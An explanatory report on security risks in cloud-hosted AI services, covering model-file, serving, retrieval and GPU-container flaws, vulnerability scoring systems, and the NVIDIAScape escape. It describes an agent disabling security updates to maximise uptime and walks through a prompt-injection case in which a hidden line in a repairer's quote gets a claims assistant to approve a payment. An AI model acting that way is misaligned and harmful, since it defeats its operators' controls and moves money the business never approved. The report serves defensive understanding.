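# Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Their Criticality in Cloud-Hosted AI Systems

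## AI systems in the cloud and where they can be attacked

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage and software over a network from a company that owns the machines. The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists resource pooling as one of five essential features. Pooling means that the provider serves many customers from the same hardware and reassigns it among them as demand changes. A customer whose data and workloads share infrastructure with those of others is called a tenant. Tenants generally cannot control which physical machine does their work. Cloud security therefore starts with the provider's promise to keep tenants on the same hardware isolated from one another.

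A cloud-hosted AI service is an application that runs on cloud infrastructure and is built around a model, today usually a large language model. A large language model continues a text by predicting one token, or small piece of text, at a time. In an agent, the model's output also triggers actions, such as searching a database or sending an email.

An organisation can use a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, where the provider runs the model and everything beneath it and the customer only sends requests, or it can self-host by renting machines and running a model on them itself. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) reports that 81% of organisations use managed AI services and 90% run models themselves, so at least 71% do both. Of those running their own, 68% received models inside third-party software, and some may not know that they have them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*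 (2026) reports that only slightly more than one in five organisations use managed AI services. Both companies sell cloud security products, and the gap between their figures suggests that such estimates depend heavily on whose systems a vendor samples and what it counts as a managed AI service.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a home insurer has put a claims assistant on its website and runs the model itself. A customer with a leaking roof asks whether the repairer's quote has arrived and whether the assistant can approve it.

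The application receives the question first. It is ordinary web software with ordinary weaknesses, such as a missing login check. AI adds a second step, in which the application puts the insurer's instructions (be polite, discuss only this customer's claim) in front of the customer's words and joins the two into a single text, the prompt. From then on, the system handles the insurer's instructions and the customer's words as the same kind of input.

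The prompt then goes to an AI gateway, software that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. LiteLLM is a well-known open-source example. Developers no longer need a key each, but storing the keys together makes the gateway an attractive target. Datadog reports that criminals steal such keys and resell the access. Many of the keys are long-lived, and 97% of the Azure customers in Datadog's sample keep the permanent keys that Azure's AI service creates by default. When a gateway serves several tenants, one tenant's traffic can also disturb another's, as *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) describes.

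The model server sits behind the gateway, where it loads the model into memory and computes replies. The model arrives as a file, often from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and some model files can run code. Pickle, an old Python format for saving objects, is usually the reason. A Pickle file contains instructions that Python executes one at a time to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions fetch a function from the software on the computer, and others call that function with arguments from the file. A legitimate file may need these instructions to rebuild a complicated model, but a malicious file uses them to run an attacker's commands while the model is loading, before any user has sent a request.

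Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF restrict a file to data in a fixed layout. Yet *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Malicious files look rare by comparison. Of the 8,859 files with a Hugging Face scan result, 21 were labelled unsafe. Loaders that permit only approved functions also help, but one of them, PickleBall, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation, which gives a busy team a reason not to use one.

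Model servers also reduce computation by processing several users' requests together and by storing partial results to reuse when prompts begin the same way. Both practices put different users' data in the same memory. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) argues that security evaluation should cover this caching, batching and reuse as well as the model's behaviour. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs another user's prompt, token by token, through a shared cache.

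In the insurer's case, the model's first output is a request for the claim file, which the application fetches from a retrieval store. This database keeps each document with a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and a search returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. A close match does not mean the user is allowed to see the document, so if several tenants share one store, a carefully worded query could return another tenant's private document. *Systematization of Knowledge* therefore recommends a separate partition for each tenant.

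The claim file contains the repairer's quote, a document that an outsider wrote. If the quote includes a line in white type with an instruction to approve it in full, the model may comply. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine can never execute the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of tokens and predicts the next. Developers can mark the quote as data, train the model to give instructions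 priority, or filter suspicious phrases. Each measure makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none reliably separates instructions from data. David C expects that there may never be a complete fix.

What an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's tools, the functions that the application runs when the model's output names them. A model without tools can only write a misleading answer. The claims assistant has a tool that approves payments, so in effect anyone whose text the model reads has that tool too. David C therefore rates the impact of prompt injection as the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. In security, a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers is called a confused deputy. One proposed safeguard, from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges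 to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, the assistant could not approve payments while processing the repairer's quote.

Every tool acts under a service identity, the cloud account whose permissions limit what a program can reach. The program often gets its credentials from the metadata service, an internal address where software on a cloud machine can read facts about that machine and, as a post on the AWS security blog explains, the credentials of any role attached to it. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* states that these credentials are temporary and that AWS replaces them automatically. This makes them safer than permanent keys, but an attacker who gets code running on the machine may be able to read them as easily as the insurer's own program does. The role's permissions then determine the blast radius, meaning everything an attacker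 could reach after taking over one component.

Agents tend to make that radius large, because refused permissions are a nuisance and the quick remedy is to grant more. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments, and the activity appears in the logs as that of a trusted agent. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the insurer's payment tool.

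The programs in a cloud AI system can run in containers or virtual machines. A container is an isolated package that holds a program and the files it needs, but it shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system, which isolates it more strongly but adds overhead. Attackers can sometimes break out of a container onto its host, which is called a container escape. In AI systems, the host is often a server full of GPUs, the processors that do a model's arithmetic. GPUs are scarce and expensive, so providers have good reason to share them among customers. An escape on a shared server may expose other customers' models and data.

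Attackers can also exploit the GPU. In an experiment with vLLM, a widely used model server, *Here is a GIFT* (2026) showed that compromised serving software could direct the GPU to run legitimate programs with malicious settings, which existing protections do not handle. Risk also depends on who owns the hardware. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* warns that newer, AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the large providers, and that the shortage of computing power encourages customers to take capacity first and ask about security later.

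### Who secures which layer

Cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for security, each securing the parts it controls. Mell and Grance distinguish three kinds of service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer controls the operating system and everything above it. With a platform service, the customer controls only its own applications and perhaps some settings. With software as a service, it controls little beyond a few user settings. A managed model is a platform service. Assuming that the insurer runs its own gateway and store in either case, it and the provider divide the work as follows.

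| Layer | Insurer hosts the model on rented machines | Insurer buys the model as a managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Application and its instructions | Insurer | Insurer |
| AI gateway | Insurer | Insurer |
| Retrieval store | Insurer | Insurer |
| Agent tools | Insurer | Insurer |
| Permissions of the service identity | Insurer | Insurer |
| Model server and model file | Insurer | Provider |
| Container and operating system under the model | Insurer | Provider |
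| GPU host and separation of tenants | Provider | Provider |

Buying the managed service shifts responsibility for two of the table's eight rows to the provider. The customer remains responsible for the others, including those where instructions mix with data and where agents hold credentials. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished AI software because it leaves them the least to secure. The reasoning is sound, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells the software.

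Several parties can share responsibility for a single attack. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer-facing chatbot reveal personal data. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting that weakness. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads, and the application's developer for guardrails and for limits on what the chatbot can read. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and responding to the incident. The framework assigns responsibility for each repair but does not help decide which repair matters most.

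### Flaws, misconfigurations and unwanted behaviour

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product's design or code that an attacker can exploit. The product's maker usually fixes it with a patch, and if the flaw becomes public, it generally receives an identifier in the public CVE catalogue. A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in a product that works as designed, so the owner has to change the setting rather than wait for a patch. The distinction is less clear when the unsafe setting is the provider's default. The security company Tenable (2025) calls one version of this the "Jenga" problem, after the block-stacking game. Providers build services on top of other services, and each inherits risky defaults from the one below, out of the customer's sight.

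An AI model can behave in unwanted ways even when the product has no flaw and nobody attacks it. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares; a Canadian court made the airline pay the customer $812.02. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Better training, tighter permissions or human review might prevent either case, but neither problem has an entry in a vulnerability database or a fixed version to install.

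The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) classifies a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because AI is present, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist without AI. By this rule the Pickle problem is a software vulnerability, although the habit of downloading models from strangers has made it much more pressing. Prompt injection is an AI vulnerability. Attackers exploit it like any other flaw, but it arises from the model's normal operation, and the most dependable defence is to configure the agent with fewer powers.

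### Severity and criticality

Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in itself, judged by how easily an attacker can exploit it and what it would damage. Criticality is how much the vulnerability matters in a particular system, based on its severity, its exposure, the likelihood of attack and the importance of what an attacker could reach through it.

Suppose the insurer's model server has a flaw that lets anyone who can send it a request run code, and the insurer has two copies of the server. One is in a test environment with public data, no route from the internet and an identity with no permissions. The other answers the claims assistant, and its identity can read every customer's file. The flaw is equally severe in both copies, but the second needs fixing today, while the first can wait for the next routine update. A less severe flaw that only exposed the gateway's stored keys would probably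 also deserve attention before the test server. Scoring systems such as CVSS, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, start from severity, but how urgently a flaw needs fixing also depends on facts that only the system's owner has.

### How often AI workloads carry serious flaws

The most quoted figures come from Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*, which found a critical vulnerability in 70% of cloud workloads with AI software installed and 50% of those without it. Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* (2025) explains that the data came from workloads in live use on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Daily Guardian's *Cloud AI Workloads Found Critically Vulnerable* gives the period as December 2022 to November 2024. Tenable sells tools for finding such flaws and says the research feeds its own product, which is a reason to look closely at what the figures count, though not to think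 them false.

Many of the flaws behind Tenable's figures have little to do with AI. According to its press release, 30% of the AI workloads had a single critical flaw in curl, a common file-transfer tool, that had been public for more than a year. ITPro's *AI is putting your cloud workloads at risk* gives a likely reason for the higher rate, which is that many AI workloads run on Unix-based systems with a great many libraries, including open-source ones. Tenable's comparison of 70% for AI workloads with 50% for others would be fairer if it accounted for the number of libraries. ITPro also prints different numbers, 72% and 59%, which would cut the gap from 20 points to 13. Tenable's own page is the more credible source for its figures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

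The report's figures on misconfiguration count organisations instead, so one bad notebook among hundreds is enough to include a company. Among organisations that had set up Google's Vertex AI notebooks, 77% had at least one running under an overprivileged default account. Among those using Amazon SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook with root access (full administrative control). Among users of Amazon Bedrock, 14% had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one store of training data. The figures show that unsafe defaults are very common among these organisations, but they don't measure how many notebooks are at risk.

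Later data suggest that the total number of flaws has since risen steeply. Datadog reports that the median cloud workload had 4 open vulnerabilities rated high or critical in February 2026 and 16 in November, and attributes the rise to AI models that find flaws quickly. Its sample is the third-party libraries in its customers' applications, whether or not those applications use AI. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could assume, and that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive, though an intruder could still use them.

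All the vulnerability counts here depend on severity labels. In a separate study of tens of thousands of applications, Datadog reassessed flaws labelled critical based on how and where the software ran, and only 18% kept the label.

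## How a vulnerability is rated: CVSS, EPSS, KEV and SSVC

The word "critical" in a vulnerability count usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 is low. A US government advisory council commissioned the system in 2003, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit organisation, has maintained it since 2005. FIRST released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023, but version 3.1, from 2019, is still in everyday use.

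CVSS rates only the severity of a flaw. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and KEV lists flaws that they have already exploited. SSVC is a decision tree that recommends an action instead of giving a score.

### The CVSS 3.1 base score

The scorer, usually the product's maker, judges eight properties of the flaw, called the base metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is. Three describe the damage to confidentiality (who can read the information), integrity (whether the information is still trustworthy) and availability (whether the system still works). The eighth, scope, records whether the attacker can cross a security boundary and harm something outside the vulnerable component's control. Each choice, except the one for scope, has a numerical value (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*).

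| Metric | Choices and their numbers |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV): where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC): whether the attack needs preparation | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR): what access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with changed scope, Low 0.68 and High 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI): whether another person must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
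| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A): how much is lost | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Scope (S): whether harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed; selects the equation |

The numbers go into the equations below, from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. ISC is an intermediate figure for the combined damage.

```
ISC            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact         = 6.42 × ISC                                        (scope unchanged)
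Impact         = 7.52 × (ISC − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISC − 0.02)^15     (scope changed)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score     = RoundUp( min( Impact + Exploitability, 10 ) )            (scope unchanged)
Base score     = RoundUp( min( 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10 ) )   (scope changed)
```

If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. RoundUp rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays 4.0.

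The flaw in the insurer's model server lets anyone who can send the server a request run code on it. If the attacker needs no account and no help from a user, and gains full control of the server but nothing beyond it, the scorer records this as a vector, a line of abbreviated choices separated by slashes. The vector starts with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, the four choices that describe the ease of attack. After them comes S:U, for unchanged scope, and the vector ends with C:H/I:H/A:H, for a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

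- ISC = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = RoundUp(9.760) = 9.8, which is critical

A single judgement can change the score a lot. If the attacker can read everything on the server but change nothing, the score falls to 7.5. If the scorer decides that the harm crosses a security boundary, it rises to 10.0. If another person has to do something first, Exploitability drops to 2.835 and the score to 8.8, which is rated high rather than critical. That last judgement is hard to make for prompt injection. The hidden line in the repairer's quote does nothing until a customer asks the claims assistant about the quote. The customer has acted, but only by using the assistant as intended, and version 3.1 has no value for user interaction between None and Required.

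Version 3.1 also lets an organisation adjust the base score. The temporal score multiplies it by three factors: how mature the attack code is, whether a fix exists, and how reliable the report is. The environmental score repeats the calculation with the organisation's own values and weights each kind of damage by its importance there. The equation caps the weighted ISC at 0.915, and the example is already at 0.9148, so the insurer would still get 9.8 even if it marked confidentiality, integrity and availability as vital. Adjustments can lower a score like this one, but they can hardly raise it to reflect the importance of the customers' files.

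### What CVSS 4.0 changed

The most important change is the removal of the Scope metric. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* replaces it with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and one for subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA), meaning anything else that is affected. A scorer can now record that a flaw does little harm to the product itself but a great deal to whatever the product connects to, a pattern that fits many AI agents.

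A scorer still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. The official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and a set of security policies. If one component exists only to serve another, such as a database that only a smart speaker uses, the two count as a single system. By that rule, the insurer's retrieval store belongs to the vulnerable system if only the claims assistant uses it, and theft of its files is scored under VC. If the claims department's other software reads the store too, it becomes a subsequent system and the same theft is scored under SC.

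FIRST also divided some of the old choices more finely. User Interaction can now be Passive, for someone who takes part without meaning to, or Active, for someone who takes a specific, deliberate action. The customer who asks about the quote fits Passive fairly well. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions in the target's deployment that the attacker does not fully control, such as a race between two processes that the attacker must win. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must defeat, and FIRST states that the number of attempts does not affect it. This leaves no obvious place in the vector for an injected instruction that works one time in five, since its unreliability comes neither from a defence nor, strictly, from how the insurer deployed the model.

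CVSS generally does not count accounts that attackers can set up for themselves as required privileges. This matters especially in the cloud, where a flaw that any new tenant could exploit after signing up may score as if it needed no account.

The threat group in CVSS 4.0 has one metric, exploit maturity, which can be set to Attacked, Proof-of-Concept or Unreported. If it is left unset, the calculation assumes Attacked, so threat information can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. The environmental metrics set the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with the highest value as the default, and let an organisation change any base metric to match its own system. For example, it can change the attack vector from Network to Adjacent on a network with no route to or from the internet. It can also make a value worse, such as when local staff have switched off a login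 that the product normally requires. The supplemental metrics, which include whether attackers can automate the attack and how hard recovery would be, do not affect the score.

FIRST asks that each published CVSS score carry a label showing which metric groups it uses: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat, CVSS-BE for base and environmental, and CVSS-BTE for all three.

CVSS version 4.0 also replaces the scoring equations with a lookup table. FIRST's committee sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets. Each set combines one of three levels for ease of access, two for complexity, five for damage to the vulnerable system and its importance, three for damage to subsequent systems, and three for exploit maturity (3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270). Experts compared vectors representing the sets, and the committee used their answers to rank the sets from least to most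 severe. It then set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical to match version 3, and spread the sets in each band across that band's scores. A calculator looks up the set's score and subtracts a small amount if the vector is milder than the worst in its set.

### EPSS and KEV

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine learning model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published CVE within the next 30 days (Help Net Security, *Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Management gets a smarter exposure score*, 2026). It produces new estimates daily. Empirical Security (2026), the company behind EPSS, announced version 5, the current version, in May 2026. This version covers more than 318,000 CVEs.

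The case for EPSS is that exploitation is rare. By Empirical Security's figures, attackers ever exploit only about 1 in 40 published vulnerabilities, while more than half have a CVSS score of 7.0 or above. If an organisation fixed everything scored 7.0 or above, about 95% of its repairs would go to flaws that nobody exploits, even if that group included every exploited flaw. The company tested EPSS on how well it ranked exploited flaws above the rest, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data. These are the developer's own figures, but both are so far above 0.025 that much of the gap would remain under a harsher test.

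EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, not on a particular company's server. The estimate also depends on what sensors detect. *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-21590, a flaw in Juniper network equipment that had an EPSS estimate of 1.7% even though attackers had already exploited it. The attack needs local access and turned up in only a few targeted operations, so the decoy machines and intrusion detectors that feed the model would rarely record it. They would probably be just as unlikely to record an attack on one insurer's agent. A flaw without a CVE gets no estimate at all, which is different from a low one.

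The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knows attackers have used, regardless of the number of victims or the CVSS score. CISA set it up in 2021, together with an order that federal agencies fix listed flaws by set deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Absence from KEV is much weaker evidence that a flaw has not been used, since attackers may exploit it for some time before CISA lists it. NIST has proposed a measure for this gap, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which estimates the chance that attackers have already used a flaw.

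Organisations struggle to keep up even with this short list. They fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

### SSVC and the 2026 rules

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. Jonathan Spring and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University. Organisations are meant to adapt the tree, so they don't all use the same one. CISA's version has four questions, and each answer selects a branch.

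1. Exploitation: is there no known attack code, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation?
2. Automatable: can attackers automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
3. Technical impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control of the affected component?
4. Mission and well-being: is the importance of what depends on that component low, medium or high?

Each path ends in one of four actions. Track means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and Track* means doing the same while monitoring the flaw more closely. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

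Suppose that attack code for the insurer's model server is public, that attackers can automate the attack, and that it gives them total control. The server behind the claims assistant has high importance, so the decision for it is Attend. The test copy has low importance, so its decision is Track. If attackers then start using the flaw, the claims server moves to Act and the test copy to Attend. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can point to the answer that caused it, which is harder to do with a CVSS score of 9.8. But the categories are coarse, so a company with forty flaws marked Act gets no help in choosing which to fix first.

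Spring now advises CISA, and SSVC's questions have a clear descendant in the agency's current rules. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which builds on the KEV order and an older directive on internet-facing systems. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter* (2026), agencies now decide by four factors:

- whether the affected system faces the internet
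- whether the flaw is in KEV
- whether attackers can automate its exploitation
- whether they gain partial or total control

If all four point to danger, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether anyone has already exploited it. Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, has made matching rules mandatory from the same date, so the directive also affects cloud providers.

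CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. This is encouraging for organisations with a backlog, but CISA chose the agency, and the figures may not be typical.

Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the directive's deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that organisations may find it hard to verify whether an attack is automatable or how much control it gives. The guidance also doesn't cover flaws without a patch. CISA itself concedes that the directive concentrates on the edge of the network. The agency argues that intruders inside the network mostly use valid credentials and unsafe settings, which call for other remedies. Leaving out unsafe settings is a large omission for cloud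 AI, because an agent's overprivileged service identity is one of them. It has no CVE, so it has no EPSS estimate and cannot appear in KEV.

### Objections and the maintainers' replies

The most common complaint about CVSS is that people use its severity score as a measure of risk. FIRST agrees with this complaint. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* reports that the version 3.1 specification already stated that CVSS measures severity and should not be the only tool for assessing risk. The labels in version 4.0 are meant to make this clearer. FIRST treats the base score as a starting point, to which the organisation adds its threat and environmental values.

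This reply is correct, but it leaves the work to the organisations least likely to do it. Public databases typically supply only the base score, so an organisation that adds nothing gets the worst case by default, and its score looks as complete as an adjusted one. In Datadog's reassessment, fewer than one in five critical flaws kept that label, which gives some idea of how much the missing step matters. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports that a new directive tells US government agencies to patch by real-world risk instead of CVSS severity.

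Scorers also disagree with one another. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) compares NIST's choices with those of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and puts their agreement at 71.3%. For the flaw CVE-2025-23385, JetBrains rated the attack complexity high and the scope changed. NIST rated the complexity low, because its analyst saw no race condition or secret that the attacker would need, and left the scope unchanged, because the analyst could not identify a security boundary. If the damage ratings are all High, both vectors score 7.8, so the score alone would hide these disagreements. By contrast, EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft AI assistant, has published scores of 9.3 and 7.5.

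FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it, so that others can see how the scorer arrived at the number. But since 15 April 2026, NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organisation that submitted the CVE has supplied one, according to Computer Weekly's *Surging CVE disclosures force NIST to shake up workflows* (2026). NIST attributes the change to the volume of submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. For many flaws, the only score will now come from the company whose product is at fault.

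A more technical objection is that the formula multiplies categories as if they were measurements. Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical are ordered, like small, medium and large, but nobody measured the distances between them to justify scoring Network 0.85 and Adjacent 0.62. The specification also does not explain why one term is raised to the fifteenth power. As Mell and colleagues recount, FIRST's committee labelled a set of real flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the labels. The mathematicians could not make it fit exactly, so the specification allows a deviation of up to 0.5 points.

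Mell and colleagues defend the CVSS equation by testing its scores against the judgements of twelve committee members. The members compared pairs drawn from 66 vectors, which together describe 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers merged the twelve rankings by vote and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that contradicted none of the merged judgements. The published scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. On this evidence, the equation works despite looking odd, and people can use it without understanding its details.

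However, the equation was designed to reproduce the committee's opinion, and the judges in the test came from the committee. The test therefore shows that the equation matches that opinion, but not whether the opinion matches the harm that flaws cause. Version 4.0 partly addresses the objection by having experts rank whole combinations of answers, whereas the earlier equation multiplied weights for single answers. The ranks are still converted to decimals, and the gap between 7.0 and 8.0 is not necessarily equal to the gap between 8.0 and 9.0.

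### Traditional scores on attacks against language models

All these systems were developed for ordinary software. In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) published an early test of how well such systems work for language models, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), theft of a model through its answers, and poisoning of its training data. They rated each attack with CVSS, SSVC, Microsoft's older DREAD scheme and the Risk Rating method of OWASP, a non-profit project on software security.

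The researchers had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) score the attacks, then averaged the answers for each factor and reviewed the reasoning themselves. They measured variation in the numerical scoring systems by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are categories, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same answer and grows as the answers spread out.

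The scores varied very little between attacks. Factors tied to a specific context, or limited to a fixed set of values as in CVSS, distinguished attacks least well, and more general factors did better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many traditional factors do not suit attacks on language models and that the field needs new ones.

That may well be right, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Averaging three raters pulls scores towards the middle, which removes some of the variation the researchers were looking for. They checked their method on nine older CVEs with known ratings and report close agreement. The CVSS vectors matched exactly for seven of the nine, but the SSVC answers matched for only one. The CVEs date from 2014 to 2019 and their ratings were public, so the models may have memorised some of them.

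Jailbreaks and prompt injections are also hard to rate because they are techniques, and the damage they cause depends on the system where someone uses them. Scorers who must rate a technique without knowing the system will tend to give similar scores, whatever scale they use.

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, reach a similar conclusion by argument instead of experiment. They note that a model that keeps learning can change after it is scored, and that an attack may worsen a system's decisions without clearly damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. They call severity scoring for AI an open problem, and their own sample entry illustrates it. The entry covers an attack that reveals whether a person's data was in a model's training set, and rates it 9.0 with one sentence of justification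 and no calculation. OWASP's later AIVSS is more conservative, keeping the CVSS score and raising it according to what an AI agent can do.

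## NVIDIAScape: an escape from a container onto a shared GPU server

CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz discovered and named NVIDIAScape, lets whoever supplies a container take full control of the GPU server that runs it, including the data and models of any other customers on that server. It is a flaw in ordinary software, unrelated to how a language model behaves. CVSS exists to rate flaws of this kind, but the organisations that rated this one disagreed, largely because the harm depends on who else uses the machine.

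### What the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does

By default, a program in a container cannot use the host's GPU, because it needs both access to the device and library files that match the host's GPU driver. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, provides both through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Wiz explains that installing the toolkit changes the settings of Docker, the best-known container software, so that every new container starts through the toolkit. The toolkit adds a start-up step that runs on the host, outside the container, and attaches the GPU and library files before the customer's program begins.

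The step needs high privileges. It also handles customer-supplied files before all of the container's restrictions are in force, so a small mistake at that point can give the customer access to the host.

Wiz calls the toolkit the industry standard and says it comes pre-installed in many AI platforms and machine images. A companion product, the GPU Operator, installs it automatically across clusters that run Kubernetes, which many companies use to spread containers over a group of machines. NVIDIA also includes its container runtime in ready-made machine images for cloud customers, such as those in NVIDIA's *NGC on Alibaba Virtual Machines*. A GPU cloud that lets customers bring their own containers therefore probably runs the toolkit.

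### How the escape works

A Linux program inherits named settings, called environment variables, from the program that started it. A container image, the package from which a container starts, can also set environment variables, which are supposed to affect only programs inside the container.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a container image's settings also affected the host. Under the industry specification for containers, one type of set-up step starts in a clean context, but another inherits the image's settings unless the developer prevents it. NVIDIA had used the second type for a step that ran with full privileges on the host. Linux has a setting that makes a program load an extra file of code before its own, and the set-up step looked for files in the container's folder. A customer could therefore supply both the setting and the file, and the host would run the customer's code as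 its most powerful user.

Wiz needed only three lines to define the malicious image. The attack does not corrupt memory or depend on lucky timing, but it must be delivered in an image. An attacker who breaks into a running container therefore cannot use this flaw without also getting a new container started.

### Discovery, fix and affected versions

Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz demonstrated the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for successful attacks on widely used products. They won $30,000 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). It was the first Pwn2Own with an AI category (SecurityWeek, 2025, *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, 59 days after the demonstration. Wiz published its account on 17 July, including a working example of the attack, so operators had two days to patch before the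 method was public.

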